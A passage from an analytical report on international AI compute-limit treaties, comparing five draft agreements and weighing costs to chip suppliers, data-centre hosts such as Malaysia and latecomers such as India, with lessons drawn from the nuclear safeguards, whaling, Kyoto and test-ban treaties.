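Withholding chips also puts the least pressure on the states whose restraint matters most. The United States is home to Nvidia, which designs the vast majority of AI chips, and China has an emerging supply chain of its own. A country that imports all its chips and trains no large models has the strongest reason to join. If enough suppliers still cooperated, the treaty could therefore gain well over a hundred members while the United States and China remained outside. A refusal by a country that depends on imported chips would be informative, because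 it would be giving up access to chips to avoid the rules.

There is still a good argument for these conditions. Belfield fears that some state might become a "compute haven" for AI developers who want to escape regulation. A state that needs certification to import chips can't easily do this. Belfield concedes that the arrangement could seem unfair, like the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it.

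### Starting with the United States and China

Scher and colleagues believe that a halt must eventually include every country, but they would begin with the United States and China. Most frontier AI development is centred in those two countries, so no agreement could work without both. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next-closest developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years.

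The treaty can also respond faster to new technology if fewer governments must approve a change. The United States and China don't trust each other, so the draft gives both of them all the information that the technical body collects and lets each run its own checks. The two might start with joint declarations and exchanges of information, then test ways of verifying limits on each other before a wider group of states adopted them. Scher and colleagues present this as an illustration and acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

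They expect nearly all other states to follow, partly from fear of superintelligence and partly because of the two countries' influence. Members could offer reluctant governments security and access to AI infrastructure, or threaten them with sanctions. If the plan worked, most states would join after the two leaders and partly because of them, so their joining would add little evidence of restraint at the frontier. Their membership would matter once developers outside the two leading countries approached the level at which those two had stopped.

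Belfield thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely. He cites general antagonism between the two countries, China's objections to American limits on chip sales, and American fears of espionage. Such an agency might have many members and still leave out China, one of the two countries with the most large models.

### The five drafts compared

The table lists each draft's threshold separately from the obligations it would place on every party. The state counts for training are based on published estimates of past training runs.

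| Draft | Trigger | States above it | Duties on every party | What non-members lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues: oversight | A training threshold (10^21 to 10^25 FLOP in the proposals they review) | About four at 10^25 | Accept audits and possible pauses if a developer crosses the threshold | No penalty in the core design |
| Trager and colleagues: certified jurisdictions | 10^24 FLOP | At least six | Adopt rules that meet the standard for certification; possibly limit trade with uncertified states | Sales of goods that involve AI; specialised chips |
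| Miotti and Wasil: compute cap | Regulation from 10^21 FLOP and a ban above 10^24, for use as well as training | At least six as developers; nearly all as users | Report large concentrations of chips; test emergency plans; protect whistleblowers | Nothing |
| Scher and colleagues: halt | Approval from 10^22 FLOP; ban above 10^24, or 10^23 for post-training; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | At least six for the 10^24 ban; probably many more for clusters | Find, register and open clusters to inspection; police research; restrict chip sales to outsiders | AI chips and the equipment to make them; other advanced chips unless authorised |
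| Belfield: chip supply | Training runs of about 10^26 FLOP, rising over time; large purchases of the most advanced chips | One known for training; more as chip importers | Adopt approved rules for frontier AI; track advanced chips | Large quantities of the most advanced AI chips |

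## Country evidence: chip suppliers, data-centre hosts and latecomers

The chip clauses in Belfield's agreement and the MIRI draft could affect suppliers such as the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and countries that host data centres, such as Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Norway. India and other latecomers have less to lose today, but they may not want to give up the chance to build large models later.

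### What suppliers could lose

The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make most of those chips. South Korea dominates advanced memory, and Japan supplies equipment and materials for chipmaking, according to *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. A cap on training would not directly require anything of these suppliers, but their customers might order less.

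How much less depends on how much of the world's AI computing the cap would leave idle. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 23 new models will pass 10^26 FLOP in 2027. If each took as much compute as Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP), together they would use about 5% of a year's computing by the AI chips that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. But Kumar and Manning also put training at 30% of AI computing, and models within a factor of ten of the largest at 90% of training, so a cap at a tenth of the largest run could affect up to 27% of all AI computing. For 23 models to use that much, each would need about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, five times as much as Grok 4.

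A hypothetical chipmaker with sales of $100 billion a year, half of them for AI, would lose $2.5 billion a year if its AI sales fell by 5% and $13.5 billion if they fell by 27%. The first-year loss could be larger, because chipmakers sell additions to the world's stock of chips. If customers own 100 units and want 200 by next year, they order 100. A cap that cut their needs by 27% would leave them wanting 146, so they would order 46 and sales would fall by 54%. If the cap cut their needs by 5%, they would order 90 and sales would fall by 10%. The chipmaker would then lose between $5 billion and $27 billion in the first year.

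These figures are probably too high for a cap alone. The chips that train a model can also run one, so if customers found other uses for half of the idle capacity, the loss would be half as large. The supplier's country would also lose less than the company lost in sales, since some of that money goes abroad for materials and machines. A halt like the one in the MIRI draft could cost suppliers more than a cap, because investors pay for data centres partly in the hope of better models.

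The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would further restrict ASML, the main Dutch supplier of chipmaking machines, from selling certain machines to Chinese customers and servicing them. The Dutch and French governments strongly oppose the bill, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). ASML earns only 1% of its revenue in Europe, so it is very exposed to export limits. It has also invested €1.7 billion in Mistral and owns about 11% of it, so a cap at 10^25 FLOP could hurt ASML as a shareholder as well as a supplier.

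Taiwan's government has authority over the world's most important chip factories, but Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations. An agency could therefore enrol all 193 UN members and still have no commitment from Taiwan.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine other governments signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The nine were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All of them belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains that began in December 2025 (VOA, 2026). The text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), uses "super intelligence", which the US government has adopted as a term for AI in general.

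The signatories declare that economic security depends on protecting sensitive technologies from theft and illicit transfer, and on protecting critical infrastructure, such as ports and energy networks, from disruption or hostile control. They also resolve to set up working groups. The text contains no threshold, inspection, deadline or penalty, and does not oblige any government to refuse a sale. The five working groups were still proposals at that stage, and participants discussed what they could deliver over the next six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency.

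Signing Pax Silica therefore did its signatories very little harm, even in their relations with China. VOA paraphrased a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson as objecting to "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI. Yet within days Australia agreed to hold a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister was promoting AI cooperation with China in healthcare and manufacturing. The Standard reports both moves and describes Pax Silica as a non-binding political declaration.

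Pax Silica has grown quickly on these terms, to 26 signatories by The Standard's count. The European Union, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece joined in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026). A News reported that an American official expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the San Francisco Declaration a week after the first ten signatories. Their signatures would be evidence that governments without frontier labs will make joint statements on AI security, but little evidence that they will pay for it.

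### The American rule on remote computing

The US government announced a much more expensive measure on the same day. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the measure was meant to stop companies from remotely using American chips they could not lawfully import. The rule took effect on 19 November, although the Bureau will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

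The main duty in the official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is to get a licence before supplying advanced chips that the exporter knows will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s. The threshold is about 47 times the MIRI draft's limit for an unregistered cluster. A customer with 750 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about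 39 days, but would need more than a year for 10^25.

Foreign data-centre operators must check who directly or indirectly owns their customers, and exporters are expected to keep records of those checks. If an operator won't provide enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before proceeding. The rule can also apply to chips already installed. An operator that starts to supply a Chinese company above the threshold must get a licence, and one that was already doing so has 90 days to get one.

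Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries. Saudi Arabia is in one of those groups. Norway is not one of the five named countries, and its data centres need a licence under the main rule only if they serve the restricted companies.

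Signing the declaration did not exempt a country's companies from the rule. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had signed, and both face licence requirements. Israel had signed too. The rule also tightens the checks that chip factories must make on chip designers, and Holland & Knight expects this to immediately disrupt Israeli designers of advanced chips unless the US government has already approved them.

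The legal basis for regulating remote computing is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had previously advised that a company providing computing capacity was outside the export rules, because it shipped nothing to the user. The Bureau had also supported a bill to extend its authority. A court could therefore narrow the duty, but companies abroad have to decide how to respond before any ruling.

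### What compliance costs Malaysia

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. In the first nine months of 2026, data centres and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment the government approved. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, thinks the country has more to lose from the American rule than any other in South-East Asia. In its worst case, reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, the rule would cut economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. For an economy of $450 billion, roughly the size of Malaysia's, that would be about $855 million.

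This worst case assumes a six-month disruption to data centres and the postponement of a quarter of the capacity under construction. A treaty that only required hosts to register chips would not normally cause either. A cap on very large training runs would not necessarily affect most of the business either. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said that Western companies dominate the largest data centres there and mostly use them for internal capacity. The CIMB figure is therefore better evidence of the cost of losing customers and delaying construction than of the cost of registering chips.

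A register would still require information that Malaysia does not have. On 12 November, before the American rule, the trade minister said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Operators would have to disclose how much electricity they use and how many GPUs (the type of chip used for most AI work) they import. The minister later limited the chip disclosures to GPUs under American export controls. A bill on data centres is due in parliament only in 2027, if the government approves it.

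Malaysia's trade ministry still lacked details of operators' customers in China after the rule took effect, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said operators had never had to disclose this information and confidentiality agreements bound most of them. Some only provide the building and its infrastructure, and may not know who ultimately uses the computers inside. He recommended a secure and confidential reporting system. Malaysia's experience suggests that under registration rules like the MIRI draft's, even a government that knows where its large data centres are would struggle to identify their users.

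The Malaysian government has mostly accepted the American duties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that it planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects so that they would comply, and Amir said, "We will comply". On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The rule already exempts American buyers from the new licence requirement for Malaysia, so the part he accepted was less burdensome than the part he rejected.

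Malaysia is responding to US law, not to an agreement it joined. The US government has warned that states which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Malaysia's compliance shows that a host will bear real costs to keep its access to chips and markets, as it might under an AI treaty that controlled the same chips.

### India and the value of waiting

India is not among the 19 states with a known model above 10^23 FLOP. It would have no run to cancel under any cap in the drafts that starts at 10^24 FLOP or more. But suppose its government sees a 5% chance that the cap will one day cost the country an industry worth $20 billion. The option cost is then

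0.05 × $20 billion = $1 billion,

before discounting. These numbers are illustrative, and no study supports 5% in particular. If the industry would take ten years to appear and the government discounts future money at 5% a year, the cost today is about $614 million. It falls to $307 million if there is an even chance that India could leave the treaty in time.

The $20 billion should include only what the cap would prevent. An Indian industry that adapted foreign models, or trained its own below the cap, might still be worth $12 billion. The loss would then be $8 billion, and the option cost would be $400 million before discounting. But a government that wants its own large models for military reasons, or to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, may value them at far more than the industry would earn.

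Latecomers also object that a limit would unfairly freeze the present ranking of countries. Whether it would depends on the treaty's rules for existing models. Suppose the leader's largest run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a latecomer's is 10^23, and both grow fivefold each year. Without a treaty, the leader's run stays 5,000 times larger. With a cap of 10^26 on new runs, the latecomer would reach the cap in a little over four years, and the leader could not train anything above it in the meantime. If the leader may keep its old model, the gap in training compute shrinks to a factor of five.

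A lower cap would be much harsher on latecomers. Under the MIRI draft, for example, xAI could continue to run Grok 4, which took 500 times as much training compute as any newcomer could legally use. The draft's limits on research would also make it harder for newcomers to get better models from small training runs. The charge that a treaty would freeze a hierarchy is fair in this case, although the leaders would be giving up their plans for larger models.

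Governments have so far objected mainly to losing access to chips, customers and markets, as in China's complaint about exclusive groupings, Malaysia's defence of non-American investors and Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act. India has a longer history of objecting to unequal limits themselves. It has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory. It did sign the San Francisco Declaration, which promises "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" and sets no limit on what India may build.

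### Moving a training run to another country

A host country that has joined the treaty can't take in developers who respond to a cap by looking for somewhere else to train, so its accession leaves them one fewer option even if nothing changes at home. The depth of the treaty for that host therefore depends on who else has joined. It is zero while nobody plans a large run there. But after other countries adopt a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a developer might want to do a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in the host country. Renting chips for that run would cost about $417 million, and the host would lose whatever part of that money it could have kept.

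One host country joining the treaty may make little difference while others remain available. Suppose ten countries outside the treaty have enough chips, and each has an independent 30% chance of accepting a displaced developer. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. The table shows how this illustrative figure changes as the countries join, assuming each one that joins enforces the cap.

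| Capable hosts still outside | Chance that at least one accepts the developer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 97% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 0 | 0% |

The first of the ten to join reduces the developer's chance by about one percentage point, and the last reduces it by 30. This is a good reason to want every capable host in the treaty, but a weaker reason to want all 193 states, because the large public cloud companies offer AI chips in only a little over thirty countries.

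The best available evidence that computing moves in this way comes from China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips in the early 2020s, as the US government tightened controls on chip exports to China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that companies based in China could not lawfully buy the chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries. New data centres in neighbouring countries met the demand for rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security now says such rentals have been illegal since 2023, which few companies seem to have realised.

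This history shows that companies will use computers in another country when the law keeps chips out of their own. It does not show how many training runs moved, because rented chips can also run finished models, and some of the imported chips were probably smuggled into China. The companies also stayed in China. If a cap applied based on where a company has its headquarters, an American laboratory could not escape it by renting chips in Malaysia. It would have to move the company, and probably many of its staff. No government has yet imposed a limit strict enough to test whether a leading laboratory would do that. If the cap applied only based on where the data centre is, renting chips abroad would be enough to escape it, and the Chinese case would be much more relevant.

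The American response shows that a supplier can stop developers from training in a host country even if the host doesn't agree. Training requires chips, and the US government can restrict American chips wherever they are. A host's commitment would matter more if the chips came from a supplier outside the treaty.

### How much notice a departing state should give

A country's position as a host can also change quickly. In the workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) uses how quickly data centres can be built to decide how long a state should have to wait before leaving a treaty. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to limit the computing used to train a model. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The members need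 to be able to withdraw in time to stay ahead of it.

The fastest plan for a data centre of about one gigawatt, the scale of the largest sites, takes 12 months, according to Epoch AI figures that Finke cites. But the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is around four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice. That is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. The recommendation assumes that members can't reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth in computing. If members controlled the supply of chips, they might have more warning.

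A four-month notice period would reduce the option cost for India, because the government could leave soon after an opportunity appeared. But the short notice would also make a host's commitment less useful for preventing relocation. If a member could start building the day it gave notice, its data centre might be ready when the notice expired. Under the MIRI draft's exit terms, the host would have to wait eight months longer and might have no chips left to put in the building.

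Finke recommends a fixed initial period for the whole agreement too, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for safely relaxing the limit. If India's 5% chance of losing an industry were spread evenly over ten years, and the limit ended after five, only half of that risk would fall while the limit was in force, and the option cost would drop from $1 billion to $500 million before discounting. But India could not count on this, because the organisation might keep the limit in place.

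### Agreements led by middle powers

Some supporters of a halt want middle powers to start without the United States and China, and to use trade to press both to join. Middle powers here are countries such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which have valuable industries but no leading AI laboratory. Claim (a) would be false under such a plan, because states with no large training runs to give up would pay to restrain the states that do.

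Such a campaign could cost suppliers far more than an ordinary cap. If nearly all of the invented chipmaker's AI customers were in the United States and China, and its government stopped those sales to put pressure on the two countries, the company would lose up to $50 billion a year, about four to twenty times the lasting loss estimated for a cap. ASML would be particularly exposed, because its most advanced machines go almost entirely to the United States and East Asia. China could also retaliate. It is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%, according to International Energy Agency data in The Standard's editorial.

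Each middle power would also be tempted to let the others bear the losses. Unbound states barely face this temptation under an ordinary cap, but would face it fully if they had to stop profitable exports. A government that joined the embargo and kept to it would give strong evidence that it wanted restraint, but the United States and China might keep training with the chips they already had.

Current cooperation among middle powers has a different aim. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, initiated a coalition of eight large European companies, including ASML, Airbus and Siemens, to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese technology. The coalition presented its plans in Paris in early December 2026. According to IO+, Macron told the summit that "Europeans have no choice but to accelerate along this path", and ASML and Mistral are jointly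 developing computing capacity in Europe to train AI models.

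## Case histories: earlier treaties in which most members gave up little

Several older treaties put nearly all of their burden on a few members, as an AI treaty with a high compute threshold would. Four of them, on nuclear inspections, whaling, greenhouse gases and nuclear tests, are old enough to show what those few members did and whether the others made any difference. Four cases chosen for their uneven burdens can't be used to estimate how often such treaties succeed, but they do show several ways a membership count can mislead.

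### Nuclear inspections where there is little to inspect

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which means accounting for their nuclear material and letting the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none of it goes into bombs. Many of these states have almost no nuclear material, so since 1974 the agency has offered them a small quantities protocol, an addition to the safeguards agreement that suspends most of its procedures. In June 2025, 99 states had one, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). That is more than half of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's work in 2025. The burden of inspection falls mainly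 on the other states, which have reactors, fuel plants or larger stocks of uranium and plutonium.

The original protocol exempted small states from almost all obligations. *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022) explains that it suspended both the initial report of a state's nuclear material and the agency's inspections. The IAEA therefore could not verify that a state qualified for the exemption, or distinguish a member with no uranium from one hiding some. It granted the exemption unless other information cast doubt on the state's claim. A state that built a nuclear facility had to give only six months' notice before putting nuclear material into it, according to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington.

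In 2005 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told its Board of Governors about these gaps. The Board chose to rewrite the protocol, which was then in force with 76 states by the IAEA's count, rather than stop offering it and ask states to give it up. *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (IAEA, 2006) contains the new text and the Board's reason for the change, which was that the old protocol was a "weakness in the safeguards system". A state that has or plans a nuclear facility no longer qualifies. States that still qualify must give the agency an initial report of their nuclear material, tell it as soon as they decide to build a facility, and allow inspections.

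The Board could not impose the new text on states that already had the old one. Each had to agree to the change in an exchange of letters, and twenty years later 13 had not. By the end of 2025, 11 remained, according to Sada El-Balad. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about whether these states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Most of them probably have nothing to hide, but Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* notes that Saudi Arabia kept the old protocol while planning nuclear power. It gave the protocol up only in the year to June 2025.

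An AI treaty could include a similar exemption for states with few chips. Such a state would declare what it has, accept an occasional check and tell the agency when it approves a large data centre. This would be a much lighter burden than the chip register in the MIRI draft, and it would give outsiders some evidence that the state really is unbound. The timing of the notice would matter more than it does for reactors, because the fastest builders have finished a large data centre in about four months. The state would need to notify the agency when the decision to build is made, as the 2005 text requires for nuclear facilities. The nuclear model fails in one respect, because chips, unlike plutonium, can be used over the internet. A developer in a country with no chips can rent them abroad, and a count of the chips on that country's territory would miss the training run.

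A few members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up much more. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and then joined in 1991. Argentina and Brazil had both enriched uranium outside full safeguards before they agreed to inspect each other and to admit the IAEA. These three cases are better evidence about restraint than the 99 states with protocols. But South Africa dismantled its bombs when the conflicts on its borders were ending and its government was preparing to hand over power, so the treaty may have confirmed a decision the government had already made for other reasons. The same possibility complicates statistical studies of the treaty.

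### Whaling and the votes of states without fleets

The International Whaling Commission sets whaling rules for its member governments. Each member has one vote, and a rule change needs three-quarters of the votes cast for or against. In 1980 the Seychelles, which had no whaling fleet, proposed a ban on hunting sperm whales. Fourteen members voted for it, six voted against and four abstained, according to NZPA-Reuter's *I.W.C. rejects bid to ban sperm-whale hunt*. The proposal failed because it received only 70% of the votes cast for or against.

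The Commission had 24 members at the time of that vote. Two years later, 37 members took part in a vote on a much broader proposal, a moratorium on all commercial whaling from 1986. It passed by 25 votes to seven (78% of the votes cast), with five abstentions. EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect* names eight countries with whaling industries: Japan, the Soviet Union, Norway, Iceland, South Korea, Peru, Brazil and Spain. Spain voted in favour, and the other seven cast all the votes against. On EBSCO's count, then, 24 of the 25 votes in favour came from countries with no whaling industry.

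The new members made this result possible. In a commission of 24, seven opponents could have blocked the moratorium even if all 17 other members had voted for it, because 17 is only 71% of 24. Countries with no whalers helped change the rules for those that had them by joining. In the earlier notation, the moratorium had no depth for the Seychelles (d = 0), but the Seychelles' vote helped lower the limit L for Japan. This is a good reply to claim (b), that the joining of unbound states shows little about a regime's power to constrain, but it applies only where those states get a vote on the rules.

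A member could still exempt itself from the change by objecting within 90 days. The Commission's secretary told governments that this period would end on 4 November 1982, in a letter reproduced by the Marine Mammal Commission, a US government agency. Norway and the Soviet Union objected, and Norway used its objection to hunt commercially again from 1993, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to fishing grounds in American waters. It then kept catching whales under a rule that allows hunting for scientific research. So countries that did not hunt whales could vote to change the rule, but it applied to a whaling country only with that country's consent or under pressure from outside the Commission.

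By the Commission's 58th annual meeting in 2006, only Japan, Norway and Iceland still hunted whales despite the ban, according to Herro's *Another close call for the whaling moratorium*. Five of EBSCO's eight whaling countries had therefore stopped. The moratorium was only partly responsible, because whalers had already hunted some species almost to extinction and the industry would have shrunk anyway.

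Countries with nothing at stake also joined the other side. At the 2006 meeting, members voted 33 to 32 that the moratorium was "no longer necessary". The resolution had no legal effect, because repeal would have needed 49 of the 65 votes. Japan tried again to lift the ban in 2018 and lost by 41 votes to 27, according to The Canary. Laos, which has no coast, voted with Japan. A government that loses nothing under either outcome can vote on principle or trade its vote for aid or goodwill from a government that cares more.

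Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling* reports that members passed a resolution supporting the moratorium by 37 votes to 12 at the 2024 meeting in Lima. The European Union had proposed the resolution in response to a recent expansion of Japanese whaling, which the Commission could no longer regulate. Support for the moratorium had risen from 60% of votes in 2018 to 76%, partly because Japan, its main opponent, had left.

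The second version of the MIRI treaty, with its elected council, is the AI draft closest to the Commission's rules. If a majority tightened the cap, the United States or China could respond as Japan did. Either would probably leave much sooner than Japan, which stayed for more than thirty years after losing the vote. Whaling was a small, declining industry in every country that still practised it, while many governments consider AI essential to their economic growth and military power.

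### The Kyoto Protocol

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised states agreed to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. They are listed in Annex I of the United Nations climate convention, which also includes Russia and other former communist countries. Article 3, as reproduced by the Latvian legal site Likumi.lv, commits the listed states to cut their combined emissions to at least 5% below the 1990 level in the years 2008 to 2012. Developing countries could join without a target. Fricker reported at the time that when the Protocol took effect in February 2005, it had 128 parties and 30 industrialised countries had binding targets, so more than three-quarters of the members did not have to cut emissions under it.

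The negotiators had made sure that these members could not bring the Protocol into force on their own. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, at least 55 parties to the climate convention had to ratify it, and the Annex I states among them had to account for at least 55% of all Annex I carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

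Iceland's ratification met the first condition in 2002. The second took more than two years longer. The United States was responsible for about 36% of the emissions that counted, and President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001. That left 64%. Russia had 17%, according to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*, and without it the most that everyone else could reach was

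64% − 17% = 47%.

Russia could therefore stop the Protocol even if every other country ratified. When the Russian parliament voted on it, 126 countries already backed it, according to International Coal News' *Kyoto one step closer with Russian tick*, but their support was not enough to bring it into force. Russia ratified on 18 November 2004, and the Protocol took effect 90 days later.

Russia's position gave it something to bargain with. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said that this was bound to help the Protocol's chances. Ratifying also required very little of Russia. Its target was to stay at its 1990 level, and its emissions had fallen far below that when the Soviet economy collapsed. Russia had a large share of the emissions but was unbound in the sense used here. Its ratification brought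 the limits into force for countries such as Canada and Japan, which did have to cut, but gave hardly any evidence of whether Russia was willing to restrain itself.

Canada's target was 6% below its 1990 level. IISD's *Putin signs on the dotted line* noted that at the end of 2004 the government still had no timeline for reaching it. Canada's emissions rose, and it left the Protocol in December 2012. LittleSis, an online database, lists 192 remaining parties. So membership grew by half between 2005 and 2012, but the United States never joined, and the Protocol lost one of the members for which its targets were hardest to meet.

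A later amendment to the Kyoto Protocol set new targets for 2013 to 2020. Japan, New Zealand and Russia had none in this second round, according to the *List of Kyoto Protocol signatories*. The amendment needed acceptance by three-quarters of the parties, or 144 of the 192, regardless of their emissions. Most of those 144 had to be states with no target, and they were slow to accept it. The amendment took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

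The list of industrialised states also went out of date. China had no target, and within a few years of the Protocol's start it was the world's largest emitter of carbon dioxide. Kazakhstan asked to join Annex I in 1999, but the parties never reached the consensus needed. An AI treaty that placed duties on named states could likewise leave out a state that later became a leading AI developer. A compute threshold does not have this weakness.

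Kyoto is also a poor guide because every country emits greenhouse gases, so members without targets were still adding to the problem the Protocol was meant to solve. In an AI treaty, members that conduct no large training runs would add almost nothing to the activity it regulates. Leaving them without duties would do much less harm, at least until one of them began to catch up.

### The test ban and its 44 named states

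The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, has a stricter formula. It cannot take effect until 44 named states have all ratified it. These are the states that had nuclear power or research reactors and belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, as Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains. The treaty would enter into force 180 days after the last of these ratifications.

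By July 2026, 188 states had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation that is preparing to run the treaty. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of them are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. Seven of these nine states have nuclear weapons. The United Kingdom and France are the only nuclear-armed states that are full parties.

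The total number of ratifications is a poor measure of how close the CTBT is to taking effect. The U.S. State Department's *Status of CTBT Signatures and Ratification* (2012) lists 157 states as having ratified, including 36 of the 44 named states. Over the next 14 years, the total rose by 22, but the number of named states that had ratified fell to 35, leaving the treaty one state further from taking effect.

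An outsider can easily notice this, because the list shows whose ratifications to look for. All nine nuclear-armed states are on it, so if the treaty ever takes effect, that will be strong evidence that they have all accepted the ban. The Kyoto formula could not provide such evidence, because it allowed the Protocol to take effect without the largest emitter.

The price is that any one of the 44 can keep the treaty out of force for everybody. Suppose each of them were 95% likely to ratify, independently of the rest. The chance that all 44 would do so is

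0.95^44 ≈ 10%.

A list of two states would have the same chance if each were 32% likely to ratify. This calculation unrealistically assumes that states decide independently, and in this case the links between them have made ratification less likely. The US Senate refused its consent in 1999, and Russia revoked its ratification to "mirror" the American position, according to the Arms Control Association. Egypt has no nuclear weapons, but its failure to ratify blocks the treaty just as China's does.

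States that can't test nuclear weapons have had their own reasons to join the test ban treaty. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it, and Persico (2026), in *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*, quotes its UN ambassador: "The Pacific has felt the pain of nuclear testing." Tonga has no bomb, but Article I, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), requires each party to prevent nuclear explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction. Foreign powers carried out many of the tests in the Pacific, so a promise not to host one has some value there. A promise not to host an AI training run moved from another country might have similar value.

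Nuclear testing has nearly stopped, even though the treaty is not in force. The CTBTO counts ten occasions since 1996 on which a state tested, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before. Only North Korea has tested in this century. For most of this period, the United States, Russia and China have therefore followed the treaty's ban without being members. The treaty does not explain the whole decline, because the main Soviet test site closed in 1991 and the United States stopped testing in 1992, four years before the treaty existed. But signing may have helped keep these states from resuming tests, since a signatory must not act against the treaty's purpose even before it ratifies.

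This restraint could end quickly. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he intended to resume American tests, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant on the treaty's thirtieth anniversary. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he has accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny.

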